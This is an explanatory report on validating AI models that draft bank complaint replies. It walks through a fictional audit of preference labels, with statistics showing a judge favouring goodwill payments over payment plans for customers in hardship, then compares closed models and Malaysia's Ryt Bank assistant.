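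This bank and its figures are fictional, but the design is realistic. In the first half of 2025, NatWest Group added AI models that help sort complaints and draft customer letters. It credits AI tools with saving its retail bank more than 70,000 hours through call summaries and simpler complaint responses. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, used supervised finetuning and DPO to train a small open-weight model to handle complaints, and it matched or beat much larger models on several measures. The complaints in the study were about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms, so the result is weak evidence about customers in debt.

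### What each view asks of the validator

A validator who tests only how the bank uses the model would collect perhaps 300 past complaints, at least 100 of them from customers in hardship. Specialists would grade the model's drafts and then the replies that staff approved. The difference between the grades measures how much the approval step helps.

Human review may help a great deal. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers find it harder to notice what a draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting, where a lawyer can look up a citation in the draft but can find a missing one only by redoing the research. Similarly, a bank assistant's reply that apologises for a late fee and refunds it looks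 complete even if it never mentions the bank's hardship programme.

The validator can test for this by slipping 50 drafts that omit a hardship offer into the staff's ordinary work. If staff catch 30 of them, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. According to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor whether human review of generative AI works.

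A validator who also examines the model would start with the labels. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) includes data selection among the design choices to assess, although it applies to a generative model only by analogy. The validator would ask why the developers trusted this judge to recognise a good complaint reply, and would have the bank's experts relabel a sample. Because the weights are open, the bank still has the model from before the finetuning and can run both versions on the same complaints to see what the 20,000 pairs changed.

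A validator who relies on developers' evidence should ask two suppliers for provenance records. The label vendor should provide a record that the bank can check against a sample of the pairs. The developer of the open-weight model should provide one for the preference data it used to train the model before the bank downloaded it.

| View | Evidence it produces | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
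| Validate the use | Rate of bad drafts and bad replies by topic; share of planted faults that staff catch | Faults in kinds of complaint nobody tested; the cause of any fault |
| Validate the model and its data | Label errors by topic; what the 20,000 pairs changed | How the model got its earlier behaviour; how many faults get past staff |
| Rely on developers' evidence | Judge, criteria and filters for both sets of preference data | Whether the records are complete; whether the drafts suit the bank's customers |

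### The label audit

The validator draws 400 pairs at random. Two experts read each complaint with its two replies in random order, without seeing the vendor's label, and choose the better reply. A third expert settles any disagreement. The experts' final choice differs from the vendor's label in 48 pairs, or 12%. Among the 40 pairs that concern customers in hardship, it differs in 14, or 35%.

| Group | Pairs | Disagreements | Rate | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
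|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 8.8–15.2% | 9.2–15.6% |
| Hardship | 40 | 14 | 35.0% | 20.2–49.8% | 22.1–50.5% |
| Everything else | 360 | 34 | 9.4% | 6.4–12.5% | 6.8–12.9% |

The simple interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval uses a slightly longer formula:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

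Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains why the simple interval is unreliable in small samples. In one of its tests with 100 data points, simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

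The choice of interval hardly matters for the bank's 400 pairs, but it matters for very small groups. Suppose only eight pairs concern bereaved customers and the experts agree with all eight labels. The simple interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if the bank had proved the labels perfect, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 32%. National bank examiners should be comfortable with this kind of reasoning, since the OCC's booklet for them, *Sampling Methodologies*, includes tables of confidence bounds.

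### Why the average hides the fault

Hardship pairs are a tenth of the sample, so their 35% rate adds only 3.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The other pairs add 8.5. If the judge had done as well on hardship pairs as on the rest, the overall rate would have been about 9.4%, which is inside the interval the bank calculated for all 400 pairs. A validator who saw only the overall rate could not have told that the judge did worse on hardship pairs.

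The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the disagreements had nothing to do with the topic, about five of the 48 would be expected among the hardship pairs, and the probability of 14 or more would be below one in 5,000. The difference would be worth taking seriously even if the validator had compared 20 topics and picked out the worst.

The same thing happens with real labels. *PolyRoute* (2026) is a benchmark for sending customer messages to the right department, with labels from one family of models. A model from another family agreed with 97.2% of the labels. Seven of the nine disagreements were in the category "other", where agreement was 92%, compared with 99% for billing and technical messages. The paper attributes this to "other" being the least clearly defined category. Some of the bank's disagreements could have a similar cause if the criteria never specified what a good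 hardship reply contains.

Whether a checker disagrees with a label also depends on how strict the checker is. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rechecked human labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and judged 18.4% of a random sample to be wrong. When two other models rechecked the same pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. The bank should therefore report how often its two experts disagreed with each other. If they differed on a third of the hardship pairs, the bank's policy may be at fault.

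Suppose the experts rarely differed with each other, and the validator reads the 40 hardship pairs one by one. In 16 of them, one reply offers a small goodwill payment and the other offers a payment plan. The experts chose the plan every time, while the judge chose the goodwill payment 14 times. The judge and the experts agreed on all of the other 24 pairs. The 35% disagreement rate on hardship pairs is therefore an average of 88% on those 16 pairs and zero on the other 24.

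With 14 of 16 labels wrong, the model would learn to offer money in place of a plan, whereas random errors at a rate of 35% would only have weakened the right preference. A judge model could plausibly have this fault, since Ng and colleagues found that language models handling complaints often offered compensation before identifying the problem.

### Further sampling

Sixteen pairs are too few to establish the pattern. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 16 is 64% to 97%, and the validator, who noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, has to confirm it on new pairs.

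The bank should sort all 20,000 pairs by topic, which would probably yield about 2,000 hardship pairs, and draw 300 of those. Another random sample would need about 3,000 pairs to include 300 about hardship. Reading the 300 would take each expert 15 hours at three minutes a pair, and would let the bank estimate the hardship error rate to within about five percentage points. About 120 of the 300 should involve the choice between a goodwill payment and a plan. The experts should also read some pairs sorted under other topics, since a customer may complain for a page about a late fee and mention a lost job only in the last line.

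The bank also has to look for similar faults in other small topics, such as fraud and bereavement. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) suggests having models from several providers label the same items, then having experts concentrate on the categories where the models disagree most. Automated flagging can work reasonably well for finding faults. In the HH-RLHF audit, Gemini judged 31.5% of the labels flagged by software to be wrong, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen labels. But a flagged sample overstates the error rate of the whole file and misses mistakes that every model makes, so the bank should keep a random sample as well.

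### From the finding to a decision

Suppose the 300 new pairs confirm the fault. The validator reads the judge's instructions, which reward replies that "settle the complaint in one message", and finds nothing in them about whether the customer can afford to pay. These instructions favor a goodwill payment over a payment plan, because only the goodwill payment settles a complaint in one message.

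The repair that takes the least work is to correct the criteria. The experts can use half of the 300 pairs to rewrite the instructions and the other half to test them, because testing on the pairs used for the rewrite would make the instructions look better than they are. If the judge's labels now differ from the experts' on 15 of the 150 test pairs, its error rate on hardship is about 10%, with an interval of 6% to 16%. That is close to its rate on other topics, so the bank could have it relabel the remaining hardship pairs. If the new instructions don't help, the experts can label all 2,000 pairs themselves in about 100 hours.

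The developers should then retrain from the version that preceded the finetuning. Training the faulty model further on good examples is riskier, since researchers have found that this can leave a fault that ordinary tests miss. The developers should test the retrained model on hardship complaints it has not seen and on other topics, because changing one set of labels can affect behaviour elsewhere.

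Until that is done, the bank can **restrict the use** by having specialists write hardship replies without a draft. How urgent this is depends on how the drafts and the staff perform in testing. If the bank receives 300 hardship complaints a month, the model omits the payment plan from 30% of drafts, and staff catch 60% of those omissions, then about 36 customers a month would receive a reply without a payment plan they should have been offered. Writing 300 replies by hand at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours every month, as long as relabeling every hardship pair once, so the restriction makes sense as a stopgap but is expensive as a permanent solution.

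For the other topics, the bank might **accept the model with a recorded limit**. If most of the 34 remaining disagreements are about tone or length, another round of labelling would gain little. The bank should record the error rate and its interval, the topics with too few pairs to judge, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and what would lead it to reconsider, such as a new product or a rise in complaints about replies.

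A validator who tested only the use might also have found the missing payment plans by checking the hardship drafts for them. The audit's advantage here was revealing the cause, and with it a fairly cheap repair. But the audit would not have revealed that staff miss 40% of the omissions.

### If the bank buys a closed model

Now change one fact. The bank buys a closed model, and the vendor will not show it the preference pairs.

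| Step | With a closed model |
|---|---|
| Grade drafts and approved replies by topic | Unchanged |
| Plant faulty drafts to test the staff | Unchanged |
| Compare the model before and after preference tuning | Impossible without the earlier version |
| Relabel a sample of pairs | Only if the vendor admits an auditor or does it for the bank |
| Correct the criteria, relabel and retrain | Only the vendor can do it |
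| Restrict the use or accept a recorded limit | Unchanged, with a longer list of unknowns |

The bank can still discover that 30% of hardship drafts leave out the payment plan. It can test whether its own instructions cause the omission by running the model without them. If they don't, the bank cannot tell whether the omission came from the vendor's preference labels or from earlier training, and it has no file to search for related faults.

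The bank may not need to know the cause of this fault to fix it. It could add a written procedure to the model's instructions, such as asking about the customer's circumstances and offering a plan before any goodwill payment. When Ng and colleagues gave models a procedure for handling complaints, GPT-5's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 2.41 to 2.84. Adding guidance from past cases to the procedure removed most of the gain, so the bank should test every addition. GPT-5 was also the study's main judge, so it may have scored its own replies generously. The bank's own experts should judge whether the procedure works for hardship cases.

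An instruction like this is a good argument against the view that a bank must see the labels, but it works only for faults the bank has found. The bank with the open-weight model can search its 20,000 pairs for others, while the bank with the closed model has to think of possible faults itself or persuade the vendor to search.

### Ryt Bank, which runs a Malaysian-built model

Ryt Bank, a digital bank in Malaysia, avoided both arrangements. Its assistant, Ryt AI, answers questions and makes payments that customers request in ordinary language. In *Banking Done Right*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe its model as a small version of ILMU with fewer than 10 billion parameters, developed entirely in-house. They argue that financial regulation requires verifiable control over training data, and that open models hosted by a bank fall short because the origin of their data is unclear.

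"In-house" is slightly inaccurate, because YTL AI Labs, part of a Malaysian utilities group, developed ILMU with Universiti Malaya. The bank therefore depends on a closely connected developer for its records. One of the paper's authors, Chee Mun Foong, lists both the laboratory and the bank as affiliations, and Kamil (2026) names Foong as the laboratory's chief executive in *YTL AI Labs, NVIDIA Partner For New AI Model*. This connection probably gives the bank far better access than most vendors would allow, but it also makes the validators' independence from the laboratory more important.

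Published accounts describe the training data only in general terms. In an interview for w.media's *ILMU* (2025), Chan Chee Seng, who led the university's team, listed public data, licensed collections and Malaysian educational, cultural and government material. The developers filled gaps with "human-guided synthetic data generation", and an in-house team annotated, filtered and validated the data. For the bank, they finetuned the part of the model that recognises what a customer wants, using about 100,000 anonymised examples of noisy, mixed-language requests. Chua and colleagues do not mention preference data. The main argument for building the model is that its lineage is traceable, but an outsider cannot check this because neither account names the model that generated the synthetic text.

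Most of the reported checks concern the assistant's use. The developers tested it on 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and experts revised, and compared it with four models from OpenAI and Google. Compliance experts also rated its safety. Before any transfer, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it. This is a better safeguard than staff approval of complaint replies, because customers know whom they meant to pay and how much, and can see a wrong amount on the screen.

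The bank tolerates hallucinations in at most 0.5% of high-stakes cases, such as transfers, and at most 2% of general questions. In live use it found them in fewer than 1.5% of all cases, mostly in answers to general questions. This average could hide a fault, as the 12% did in the label audit. If general questions made up a quarter of cases and produced nearly all the hallucinations, their rate could approach 6%, three times the limit. Chua and colleagues do not give the shares needed to rule this out. They describe hallucinations in transactions as rare but report no separate rate. A tester would need about 600 transactions without a hallucination to be 95% confident that the assistant meets the 0.5% limit.

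Under its published instructions, the assistant sorts messages into six categories, including payments, account questions and casual chat, but none for complaints or financial difficulty. It would probably treat a message from a customer who cannot pay as a general question. For general questions, the model is instructed both to stay within the bank's reference material and to answer general financial questions from "common financial knowledge". A validator should test which instruction the model follows when a customer asks about emptying a savings account.

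The assistant also discards prompts and answers when a session ends. This protects customers' privacy, but a validator who wanted experts to grade real hardship conversations would need an approved way to keep some. That need has grown as the bank has gained users. Chua and colleagues reported more than 50,000 users in 2025. A Tencent press release published by AAP, *Tencent Cloud Partners with Ryt Bank to Deliver AI-Powered Banking in Malaysia*, put the total above 1.2 million just over seven months after launch, with nearly half of customers using Ryt AI.

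A developer can also be sure of its models' provenance only while it keeps building them from scratch. Kamil reported that in March 2026 YTL AI Labs announced another ILMU model, this one based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. There is no sign that Ryt Bank uses it. If the bank did, its validators would have to trace the model's behaviour through Nvidia's judges as well as the laboratory's own records.
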